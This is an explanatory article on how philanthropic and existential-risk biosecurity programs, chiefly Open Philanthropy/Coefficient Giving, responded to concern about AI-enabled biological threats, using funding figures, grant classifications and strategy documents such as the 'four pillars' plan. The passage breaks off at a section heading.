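# How biosecurity programs at existential-risk organizations turned toward AI-enabled biological threats

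## Biosecurity at existential-risk organizations before 2023

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and limit outbreaks of dangerous disease, above all those that people cause on purpose or by accident. Governments pay for most of it. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of philanthropic funders and research centers has concentrated on biological disasters that might do lasting damage to civilization or cause human extinction. Several of them are existential-risk organizations, whose stated purpose is to make human extinction or the collapse of civilization less likely. After COVID-19, these groups worked on pandemic preparedness, which covers outbreaks of any origin and includes surveillance, vaccines, protective equipment and health systems. From 2023, they increasingly justified and organized the work around the danger that artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons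 or make them itself.

By 2023, the main funder had worried about engineered pathogens for years, for reasons unrelated to AI. This history doesn't fit well with the idea that AI drew public-health people away from public health.

### What biosecurity covers

Laboratory staff use "biosecurity" narrowly, to mean guarding against theft and deliberate misuse, and use "biosafety" for guarding against accidental exposure and release. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* gives US government definitions along these lines. Funders used "biosecurity" more broadly. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, an exploratory study from 2014, grouped natural pandemics, biological attacks, and "dual-use" research, which is legitimate science that could also do harm, through a leak or by giving someone else a method. Paula Olsiewski of the Sloan Foundation had told Open Philanthropy's staff that people group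 the three because better public health preparation would help against all of them.

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage to civilization. In *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017), staff at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described such an event as a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and companies together could not control. Their definition covers natural, accidental and deliberate causes and specifies no death toll.

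Other definitions of a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) did include numerical thresholds, but these differed widely. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) loosely set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 100 million deaths. Gregory Lewis of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used a much higher rough indicator, the death of 10% of humanity, or nearly 800 million people, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a 2020 guide published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Lewis cited a worst-case model in which antibiotic resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years, and concluded that this would be a disaster but not a GCBR. It might just count under the lower threshold. COVID-19 also fell short of Lewis's threshold, and Ebola and Zika, the outbreaks most people think of when they hear of biological risk,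 fall far short of both.

### The organizations

Open Philanthropy, which announced in November 2025 that it had been renamed Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025), is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and its biosecurity program has given away more than $260 million. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, part of the university's school of public health in Baltimore, studies epidemics and disasters and how to prepare for them. NTI | bio is the biological program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* describes its work with Johns Hopkins on an index of preparedness in 195 countries. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank on extreme risks. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with ties to a research group at MIT, does technical research on preventing catastrophic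 pandemics. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University analyzes what new technologies, especially AI, mean for security. RAND is a large American policy research institution. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were university centers for research on threats to human survival. Their researchers took part in the horizon scan reported in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017).

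Johns Hopkins, NTI, RAND and CSET have wider missions and are not existential-risk organizations in the strict sense. This section includes them because they work on the same catastrophes, often with funding from the same sources. Open Philanthropy paid for the Johns Hopkins work on GCBRs, including the definition of the term, and has also made grants to SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

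People also move between these organizations. Jaime Yassif spoke for Open Philanthropy when Johns Hopkins published its definition in 2017, and by 2023 she was a vice president at NTI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who wrote the cost-effectiveness paper with Piers Millett while at the Oxford institute, now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund. Agreement among several of these organizations about a threat is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

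### Engineered threats came before AI

In 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that natural pandemics were probably the largest current threat, and that new biotechnology could bring larger ones over the medium or long term. Claire Zabel, who worked there, gave a different ranking in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (Zabel, 2017), a talk to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. She ranked deliberate attack as the biggest risk, laboratory accidents somewhere in the middle, and natural outbreaks low. The rankings differ partly because the staff had considered harm in general, while Zabel considered what could derail the long-term future.

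She argued that natural pandemics were the lesser threat because no disease has brought humanity near collapse in recent times, and she knew of only one confirmed mammal species that a pathogen had wiped out. Medicine has also improved greatly, and very lethal diseases tend to incapacitate or kill their hosts before they can infect many others. As counterarguments, she cited air travel and an economy so interdependent that a local collapse might spread. She also granted that the lack of precedent counts against deliberate catastrophe too, since there have been very few biological attacks. Her ranking therefore rested less on history than on a forecast about technology. Gene editing was giving more people the ability to alter organisms, DNA synthesis was getting cheaper, and both were moving faster than governments could regulate them.

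In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord later put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.01% from natural ones.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the survey subjective and unreliable, and they also built rough models. One uses the observation that deaths in terrorist attacks follow a power law. For chemical and biological attacks, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. If that ratio held at every scale, the share of attacks killing more than five billion people would be $(5\times10^9)^{-0.5}$, or about 0.000014. If there is one attack a year and one in ten attacks of that size causes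 extinction, the annual risk is about 1.4 in a million. Over a century that comes to 0.014%, less than a hundredth of the survey's 2%.

Neither number is very reliable. The second extrapolates from attacks that mostly killed nobody to one that kills most of humanity, and the authors called such estimates first guesses. Their argument required only that the probability not be negligible, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. But they added that models based on past attacks leave out what they saw in 2017 as the main source of future risk, biotechnology that could "radically democratize the ability to build advanced bioweapons".

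The funder's priorities therefore differed from those of a health ministry. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* (2018) that it was concerned about natural "and to a greater extent engineered" pathogens. The projects it listed resemble public health work, including drugs that work against many viruses at once and the ability to confer immunity against a new pathogen in under 100 days, but staff chose among them differently. They gave diagnostics low priority partly because better tests would also help with common diseases, so others would probably pay for them. They planned to fund broad-spectrum antivirals, which few others were supporting. Zabel likewise expected antibiotic resistance, a central worry of ordinary public health, to remain a low priority.

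She acknowledged the distance between her employer and the field. Until recently, she said, talk of more than a million deaths had been close to taboo among biosecurity specialists, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who wanted to work on events of that size. She attributed this partly to scarce funding, which pushed researchers toward small outbreaks because those looked relevant. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, which drew on research in 2017 and 2018 into how to talk to the public about GCBRs, described them as the concern of "a discrete set of scientists and organizations". By 2019 an objection to the influence of such a dominant funder had been published, so tension between Open Philanthropy's funding and the wider field predated any over AI.

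### From 2015 to the chatbots

Open Philanthropy began its biosecurity work in 2015, five years before COVID-19. One early grant went to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former policymakers and experts reviewing US biodefense. When making a later grant, Open Philanthropy noted that US biodefense goals overlapped substantially with its own aim but did not match it.

The funder also began paying for AI safety research in 2015. Although it had taken AI seriously as a danger from the start, it made its case for biosecurity on other grounds. In her talk, Zabel treated AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) as a separate cause to compare with biosecurity.

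A few specialists had already connected biosecurity and AI. *BIO PLUS X* (2019), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has separate parts on 3D printing, artificial intelligence and robotics as technologies converging with biology.

Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a program page from after the COVID-19 outbreak, says the pandemic strengthened the staff's resolve. It discusses engineered pandemics, "whether via accidents or misuse", but does not mention AI. Governments wrote preparedness plans after the outbreak, including one the White House published in September 2021. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) of NTI called COVID-19 a warning shot and said the next event could be as bad or substantially worse.

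Political interest in pandemics did not last. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, reports that RAND chief executive Jason Matheny told the group that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were sick of paying for the subject. One possible, less flattering explanation for the later turn toward AI is that people whose views about biology had not changed began talking about AI because officials wanted to hear about it and no longer wanted to hear about pandemics.

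OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, it ran an early version of a safety evaluation on the model. Within months, researchers in the Open Philanthropy network were writing about what such systems might mean for biological weapons.

### Two kinds of AI and two worries

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gave the discussion much of its vocabulary. Jonas Sandbrink was a researcher in Oxford's medical faculty, and Open Philanthropy funded his doctorate. In the paper, he distinguished two kinds of system.

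A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general AI system that learns mainly from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot. Most people who might want to cause a pandemic could not do it, and the worry is that an LLM might remove some of the obstacles. It can pull together scattered knowledge, adapt it to a beginner and point out problems the beginner didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink used the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols but still failed in the laboratory, where good advice at the right moment might have helped him succeed.

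How much a chatbot would have changed depends on tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that nobody writes down. Some of it is manual, such as handling a pipette, and Sandbrink thought a chatbot would do little to help people acquire that. A chatbot seemed more likely to help with unpublished adjustments to a protocol that a colleague could explain, and with knowledge spread across specialists in different fields. He expected manual skill to become less of a barrier only later, if AI systems came to run laboratory robots.

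A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. The worry is that such tools could increase the harm that the most skilled people are able to cause. Natural pathogens may face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often, which a designer might be able to avoid. States that gave up on biological weapons because they were unpredictable might find them more attractive if design made them predictable. A more immediate concern is synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers check their customers and what they order. The sequence checks look for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, so a tool that produces a working molecule with an unfamiliar sequence could get around them. In 2023, these tools could design only fairly simple proteins with single functions.

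An LLM might also let a less skilled person operate a design tool, which would combine the two risks. Sandbrink nonetheless called the risks he described "still largely speculative" and asked for studies of uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a biological task with AI than without it. Early attention went mostly to the possibility that chatbots would give novices uplift. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, called that hypothesis controversial and thought the specialized tools might be the greater danger.

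Both worries resembled earlier ones. Zabel had said in 2017 that gene editing reduced the knowledge a person would need and expanded what anyone could create, and Open Philanthropy had expected in 2014 that making dangerous pathogens would come to require less training. Because AI fitted this existing argument, it is harder to tell from the argument alone whether AI changed anyone's priorities or just became the newest example.

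The field calls the subject AIxBio, a term that covers work on both the benefits and the dangers of applying AI to biology. A US congressional commission on biotechnology was using the term by January 2024 (NSCEB, 2024). The commission distinguished LLMs from design tools, much as Sandbrink had, and told policymakers to consider the user's skill and intent as well as the tool.

### What would count as a change

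"Biosecurity turned toward AI" could mean several things, some of which could be true without the others. It could mean that funders began to justify biosecurity work by citing AI, where they had once cited gene editing and cheap DNA. It could mean that AI-specific work received a larger share of the money, in which case it matters whether the total budget was growing or the money came at the expense of vaccines, respirators and pathogen detection. It could also mean that organizations started projects that would have no point in a world without AI, which would include testing whether a chatbot helps novices but not developing an air filter. For staffing, the relevant measure is standalone biosecurity expertise, meaning the staff, posts and programs whose purpose does not depend on AI. Finally, the change may have been mainly in the labels, with "AIxBio" applied to work that would have gone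 ahead anyway.

In comments to the US standards agency on the 2023 executive order on AI, SecureBio still described its specialty as catastrophic pandemics driven by synthetic biology and bioengineering. It added that rapid progress in AI over the previous year had led it to expand its technical team to study misuse, particularly of LLMs. SecureBio's reasons for working on biosecurity had broadened along with its staff, but budgets and staff lists would be needed to tell whether the older work grew, held steady or lost its best people to the AI work.

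## What the spending records show

### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, has increased its biosecurity funding about fivefold in two years. It committed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in 2026 by about September, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking. These increases suggest that AI work has not drawn money away from biosecurity.

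AI grew at a similar rate from a base more than five times as large.

| Year | Biosecurity | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million | 18% |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | 19% |
| 2026 | over $150 million so far | over $1 billion projected for the year | about 15% |

The 15% may not reflect a decline, because it divides about eight months of biosecurity grants by a projection for twelve months of AI grants. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace until December, the year's total would be $150 million × 12/8, or $225 million, and the ratio would be about 22%. Large grants arrive unevenly, so this isn't a forecast. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Both 2026 figures are also minimums. Biosecurity funding has therefore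 probably stayed roughly the same size relative to AI funding, while the dollar gap has grown from $138 million in 2024 to roughly $800 million.

The AI totals may also be incomplete. The post describes them as covering technical safety, security and field-building. It doesn't list policy, although it says elsewhere that Coefficient Giving has hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. If policy grants are missing, biosecurity spending was smaller relative to AI spending than the table suggests in all three years.

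These figures are all commitments, which can run for several years. In November 2024 the funder awarded SecureBio $4 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*. It awarded $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, in the same month, according to Longterm Wiki's *Council on Strategic Risks — Biosecurity Fellowships, Policy, and General Operations* (2026). If the annual totals count each grant in full when it is awarded, these two make up about a third of biosecurity's 2024 figure. On the AI side, a single grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research, about as much as the whole biosecurity program had committed in 2026 up to that point.

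The series covers only three years, but earlier grants show that 2024 was not an unusually low year that exaggerates the later growth. In February 2024, Open Philanthropy's grants database showed $191 million in biosecurity grants since the program began in 2015, or a little over $20 million a year. The growth also exceeded the funder's own plans. Staff wrote in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for biosecurity projects that closed in May, that they expected to give more than $100 million during the year.

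### How large a part of the field this is

In early 2024, a researcher on contract to Open Philanthropy estimated that foundations spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity. Effective altruist funders supplied about 4% of that.

The researcher paired about twenty search terms, such as "far-UVC" and "influenza", with words such as "grant" and "foundation", read the first five to ten pages of Google results, and noted every foundation mentioned. For each one, the researcher guessed low and high figures for its annual biosecurity spending and usually took the midpoint. The guesses added up to between $780 million and $1.6 billion. As a top-down check, the researcher averaged five rough estimates of all public health philanthropy and assumed that 1% of it went to biosecurity. This gave $1.3 billion, which the researcher treated as a ceiling.

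Most of the money came from the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation (about $330 million), the vaccine coalition CEPI (about $180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation (about $110 million). Some of this money may be counted twice, because Gates also gives to CEPI. Open Philanthropy, at $30 million, ranked somewhere between fourth and eighth.

The exercise took about 40 hours. The researcher was roughly 70% confident that the figures were right within a factor of two or three, or within a factor of five if the definition of biosecurity was in doubt. The definition matters a lot. This one includes work on antibiotic resistance, although Open Philanthropy's own staff had expected that work to remain a low priority.

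The most serious mistake readers found was in the US share of government biosecurity spending worldwide, which the researcher had put at about 90%. The researcher had read $88.2 billion as one year's US budget, when it was the Biden administration's request for five years of funding. Actual US spending in 2023 was about $24 billion, or about 25% of the researcher's guess of $100 billion for all governments. But that guess had relied on the mistaken number, so the researcher now treats it as an upper bound and no longer gives a US share. Another reader noticed that the spreadsheet had not divided each foundation's money among its areas of interest. Correcting this changed the breakdown only modestly.

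Another estimate from the same exercise matters more for the question of influence. The researcher agreed, without much confidence, that effective altruists supply more than 80% of the philanthropic money aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risks. The calculation is partly circular, because the researcher estimated spending on these risks by adding up the budgets of funders in or near effective altruism, so the total naturally came close to what those funders spend. The better evidence is that searches for work on pandemic-proof protective equipment, or for detection projects aimed at catastrophic outbreaks, found hardly anyone else involved. Policy groups outside the movement that worked on such risks, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins center, were mostly Open Philanthropy grantees as well.

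Open Philanthropy was therefore a minor funder of biosecurity overall but the dominant funder of philanthropic work on catastrophic outbreaks. A change in its priorities could redirect most of that work while barely affecting vaccine research or disease surveillance. Practitioners have worried about this dependence on one funder. It has probably deepened since, given that a budget of $150 million would rank fourth against the other foundations' 2024 figures.

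The corrected breakdown showed $1.5 million for AI and biology, compared with $309 million for rapid vaccines and $205 million for disease surveillance. But the researcher had left AI safety budgets out of the study and thought that they funded much of the work on AI misuse. Within the biosecurity budgets, the researcher guessed that projects explicitly aimed at AI-enabled biological risk received between $1 million and $10 million a year, but had no good figure for the total.

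### Sorting the grants

Going through the grants themselves is a more direct way to look for a turn toward AI. Here a grant is AI-specific if it would have no purpose without AI. It is AI-motivated if the work would make sense anyway but the funder gives AI as a reason for paying. It is independent of AI if the title, the description or the recipient's only line of work shows a purpose that doesn't rely on AI, and the funder does not mention AI. General support and broad fellowships are labeled "cannot tell" because the recipient could spend the money on AI or on something else.

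The sample comes from a list of 25 grants that Open Philanthropy published. The grants appear to date from about 2023 to 2025, judging by their titles. Eighteen of them carry the biosecurity label and are worth at least $100,000 each, and these total $31.8 million.

| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Relation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Strategic Risks, fellowships, policy and operations | $6,530,000 | Cannot tell |
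| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, general support | $5,119,246 | Cannot tell |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, general support | $4,600,000 | Cannot tell |
| SecureBio, general support | $4,000,000 | Cannot tell |
| SecureBio, Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3,430,000 | Independent |
| Exscientia, research toward an antiviral drug | $2,300,000 | Independent |
| Eradivir, influenza drug | $1,000,000 | Independent |
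| Blueprint Biosecurity, general support | $900,000 | Independent |
| University of Pretoria, far-UVC study | $754,525 | Independent |
| SecureBio, pathogen early warning | $570,000 | Independent |
| Brown University, Pandemic Center | $450,000 | Cannot tell |
| University of Utah, henipavirus drugs | $427,900 | Independent |
| Convergent Research, biosecurity projects | $400,000 | Cannot tell |
| Rutgers University, discussions of life sciences governance | $400,000 | Cannot tell |
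| University of Maryland, policy fellowship | $286,000 | Cannot tell |
| MIT Media Lab, general support | $264,000 | Cannot tell |
| Science History Institute, conference fellowships | $250,000 | Cannot tell |
| Council on Strategic Risks, fellowship | $141,222 | Cannot tell |

The Nucleic Acid Observatory sequences genetic material to detect new pathogens. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light meant to disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Blueprint Biosecurity's grant was for general support, but it counts as independent because the organization works on protective equipment and clean air.

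No grant in the sample is identifiably AI-specific or AI-motivated. Seven grants, worth $9.4 million, are independent of AI, and the other eleven, worth $22.4 million, can't be classified, so AI's share of the money could be anywhere from 0% to 71%. The uncertainty comes mainly from the four largest grants, which make up almost two-thirds of the total and leave their recipients free to change direction.

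At least two of those recipients did take up AI. SecureBio had already expanded its technical team to study the misuse of language models when the funder described it as developing technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics, without mentioning AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, formerly the Blue Ribbon Study Panel, held a public meeting on AI and biological threats in June 2026. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that the commission then added AI as the sixteenth entry on its list of technology priorities. The commission's grant was for general support, so some of the money may have paid for that work. But SecureBio received as much for detecting pathogens, across two grants, as it did for general support.

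The sample contains nothing from 2021 or 2022, before chatbots became a concern, so it can't show how spending changed once they did. It also contains nothing from 2026, when the money grew most. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals names some of its past grantees without giving amounts, including two whose purposes don't depend on AI. ProEquip works on stockpiles of respiratory protection for critical workers, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund coordinates scientists' response to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize.

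The funder's labels can be misleading. A $2.32 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks appears in the same list as the biosecurity grants but is labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", although its title mentions neither AI nor biology. Adding it to the sample as an AI grant would raise AI's share from zero to about 7%, but a search limited to grants with the biosecurity label would miss it.

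Two people on an effective altruist forum ran into the same problem. One claimed that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work already focused on AIxBio "quite a bit", but the other had searched the grants database and found nothing. The first replied that the grants went to groups and individuals working in the area, so the relevant money was included in much of the general biosecurity spending, and that several Open Philanthropy employees also worked on the topic directly. They could both be right, since the grant titles in the sample match what the second person found but don't show how grantees use the money.

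### Other money

The Coefficient Giving series starts after FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. The collapse also ended the FTX Future Fund, which had named biological risk among its priorities. Some of the later growth in the series may therefore have replaced money that the fund would otherwise have given.

According to the 2024 estimate, smaller funders of work on catastrophic outbreaks included Effective Giving at $10 million a year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $1.7 million and Founders Pledge at $1 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million made up 70% of the four funders' combined $42.7 million. That total excludes Sentinel Bio, a specialist biosecurity funder, and the Future of Life Institute, better known for its work on AI. Counting their grants would lower Open Philanthropy's share, but probably not enough to end its dominance.

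AI companies have become another source of funding, and their contributions are the clearest case of money given for AI-related reasons. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offered trusted institutions access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for work on vaccines, drugs, diagnostics and early warning. It also promised to test its models' biological capabilities and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI named no budget for the plan, which covers natural as well as deliberate outbreaks, and acknowledged that many biological threats have causes unrelated to AI.

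OpenAI has also invested in biodefense startups. The Miami Herald reports that it put $30 million into Valthos, which works on threat detection, in October 2025, and $15 million into Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against biological attacks, in November. Other accounts give those sums as the totals for the companies' funding rounds, in which case OpenAI's own contribution could have been much smaller. Either way, these are investments, so adding them to grant totals would mix two kinds of money.

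The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's spending is harder to assess. OpenAI made biosecurity one strand of the Foundation's "AI resilience" program and said it should cover both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the Foundation committed to investing at least $1 billion over the next year in AI resilience, life sciences, jobs and other programs, but gave no figure for biosecurity. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the first $100 million of life sciences grants targeted diseases such as Alzheimer's. It would therefore be seriously misleading to use the $1 billion as a measure of biosecurity funding.

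Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has been promised £100 million in public funding and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* converts the public funding to $134 million, not far below Coefficient Giving's biosecurity total for 2026 so far. The companies' contribution consists of computing and model credits, access to models and technical support. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price, and the lab can't use them to hire scientists.

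The lab will initially work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, both of which pandemic specialists wanted long before ChatGPT. The British government has also kept funding biosecurity projects that are not labeled as AI. The Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK government and UKRI invest £54m to tackle biosecurity threats* describes 18 projects on epidemics, antibiotic resistance and animal vaccines. On these figures, an AI program received almost twice as much public money as a set of conventional ones, although both amounts are far smaller than the country's whole biosecurity budget.

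US government budgets are far larger than all of this. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut $361 million, about 36%, from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the development of vaccines and drugs against biological threats. It would also have cut $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products, and halved the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts and slightly increased funding for BARDA and BioShield. But the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines for respiratory viruses. That was more than three times what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by about September.

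The administration made these cuts to reduce federal spending in general, and none of them had much to do with AI. The government also continued to support outbreak work. Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, reported a State Department funding call worth an estimated $290 million for surveillance, laboratories and rapid response in the early stages of outbreaks. Biosecurity jobs that depend on federal money are much more exposed to decisions like these than to a change of emphasis at a foundation. Past surges in US funding also followed events more than forecasts. Biodefense spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002 after the anthrax letters, and much of the new money went to protection against anthrax.

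Other foundations still fund pandemic work for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2026, Wellcome awarded Brown University's Pandemic Center, one of the recipients in the sample, a grant to improve surveillance of climate-sensitive diseases (Brown University Pandemic Center, *Global Charitable Foundation Wellcome Awards Grant to Pandemic Center for Groundbreaking Work*, 2026).

### Motive

Grant records reveal little about why a funder made a grant. The public description of SecureBio's $4 million grant is a few lines long. Staff may have approved it because of AI, because of synthetic biology, or because they trusted SecureBio's leaders, and the database entry would look the same in each case.

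The problem is worse for measures that protect against almost any pathogen. A stockpile of respirators would help against a virus designed with AI, a virus engineered without it, and a bad influenza. If staff bought more respirators because they had become more worried about AI, the classification above would count the purchases as work independent of AI and miss the change completely. It could also miss AI-specific work that Coefficient Giving pays for from its AI budget, which might reasonably include a study of chatbots and biological weapons.

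The timing of the increase doesn't settle whether concern about AI caused it either. In the post with the spending totals, the head of grantmaking attributed the urgency of the AI work to rapid progress in AI and a possible wave of new donors. All the example grants went to AI projects, and the post doesn't separately explain the growth in biosecurity. Coefficient Giving was also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026), a separate call for new global health funds, gives preparation for billions of dollars in new philanthropic capital as the main reason for the increase. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money to global health programs, announced its own share of the expansion in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Biosecurity would probably have received more money in 2026 even if nobody on its staff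 had worried about AI, though perhaps not five times as much as in 2024.

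## What the funders' strategy documents say

Grant records rarely give reasons, but strategy documents do, and they separate the threats that worry a funder from the projects it wants to fund. In Coefficient Giving's documents, AI has become a large part of the threat since 2023 but has changed the projects less. Most of the work the biosecurity team asked for in 2026 would be worth doing even if AI did not exist, and the team's director had published some of the same ideas before ChatGPT was released. The clear exception is new work on testing and safeguarding AI models.

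### The list from 2022

In January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* described projects that Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought could reduce catastrophic biological risk. They wanted a center that would scan samples from volunteer travelers for any dangerous pathogen, including unknown ones. They also wanted protective suits that millions of workers could wear, better ways to sterilize air and surfaces, and refuges where some people would always be in quarantine. They proposed strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which had a staff of four and no means of verification.

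The document showed clear concern about engineered pathogens but mentioned AI only as a competing cause. It said that AI might be 10 to 100 times more important than biosecurity from a purely longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future. It did not discuss whether AI could help someone make a pathogen.

Before the chatbots came out, they already had doubts about medical countermeasures, the vaccines, drugs and diagnostics used against a biological threat. They were not yet ready to recommend large projects in this area, partly because some of the research could backfire. For example, vaccine platforms that use viruses as carriers might speed up viral engineering. Open Philanthropy's staff had been keener in 2018, when they planned to fund broad-spectrum antivirals.

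A public list like this may deliberately omit things, because biosecurity specialists try not to spread information that could help an attacker. One commenter on the post, who had worked in the field for a year and a half, wrote that purely defensive projects such as sterilization and refuges are much less risky to discuss openly than antivirals or vaccines.

The version of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity web page from after the COVID-19 outbreak discussed engineered pandemics but didn't mention AI. By June 2026 the organization, under its new name, was warning on the page that advances in biotechnology and AI could make future biological risks worse than natural diseases. But the grantee work listed there could all be justified without AI: affordable respirators, genetic sequencing to detect pathogens, far-UVC light, and governance of biological weapons, risky research, mirror bacteria and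 DNA synthesis.

### The four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie published his plan for surviving a biological catastrophe in *The four pillars* in October 2025, drawing on research by his colleagues Adin Richards and Damon Binder. The usual way to prepare is to list the most threatening pathogens and develop a vaccine or drug for each. He thought this worked well for natural outbreaks but was "ultimately doomed against a determined adversary". Nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and most lists would have left out mirror bacteria. An attacker can also change a pathogen to defeat the treatment, as Soviet weapons scientists did when they engineered a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics.

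His alternative relies on constraints that apply to every pathogen. A pathogen has to enter a body before it can do harm. To cause a catastrophe, it also has to spread widely and damage people's health, which gives someone a chance to detect it. A defense that exploits these constraints should still work if the attacker is more inventive than the defender expected.

Personal protective equipment is the first pillar, and Snyder-Beattie focused on the lungs because he considered them the hardest route of infection to block. He favored the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask that typically keeps out at least 99% of particles. If two people wear masks that also filter exhaled air, each mask cuts exposure by a factor of 100, and together they cut it by a factor of 10,000. He thought this might be enough to block any airborne disease that spreads between people.

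Snyder-Beattie estimated that a US stockpile of 30 million respirators could be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or less than $17 each. Workers who keep power, water and hospitals running would have priority. The plan depends on cheaper masks, because he put the current price at under $50, and at $50 each the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, he said he was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10.

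Snyder-Beattie's second pillar, "biohardening", means making buildings resistant to pathogens with air filters, ultraviolet light or disinfectant vapors, so that people have somewhere to take their masks off. He aims for a randomly chosen group of people to be able to retrofit a building within two weeks and reduce pathogens from outside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. This pillar is much less certain than the masks. He told 80,000 Hours that glycol vapors might reduce airborne pathogens 10,000-fold in a sealed space, but only about 30-fold once he allowed for air moving in and out. He also acknowledged that some of the improvised methods worked only in theory so far.

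The goal of the third pillar, detection, is to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month, growing about 1,000-fold, so someone would have to notice the pathogen when it had infected about 0.1% of people. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's sequencing project, would be able to detect a pathogen that had infected about 1% of people, which would give about 20 days' warning on the same simple model. Detecting it at 0.1% would take roughly ten times as much sampling, and he agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that the cost was a big problem.

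Medical countermeasures are the last pillar and are meant to end the emergency eventually. Snyder-Beattie expects scientists to develop them once they know what is spreading, while the other defenses protect people in the meantime. In the interview, he offered a speculative argument for optimism that he calls the "wrench hypothesis". Anything that reproduces has to take in nutrients and use delicate molecular machinery, so there should always be some molecule that jams it. His headline estimate was that the other three pillars, without medical countermeasures, might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

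Snyder-Beattie says little about AI in the essay. He suggests that an AI assistant could help people retrofit buildings. He also considers the possibility that attackers could use AI to disguise a pathogen from screening, and answers that defenders should be able to use the same tools to find it. He mentions mirror bacteria in his opening paragraph, and they are the reason for much of the detail about masks and buildings.

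### Why biology and not AI

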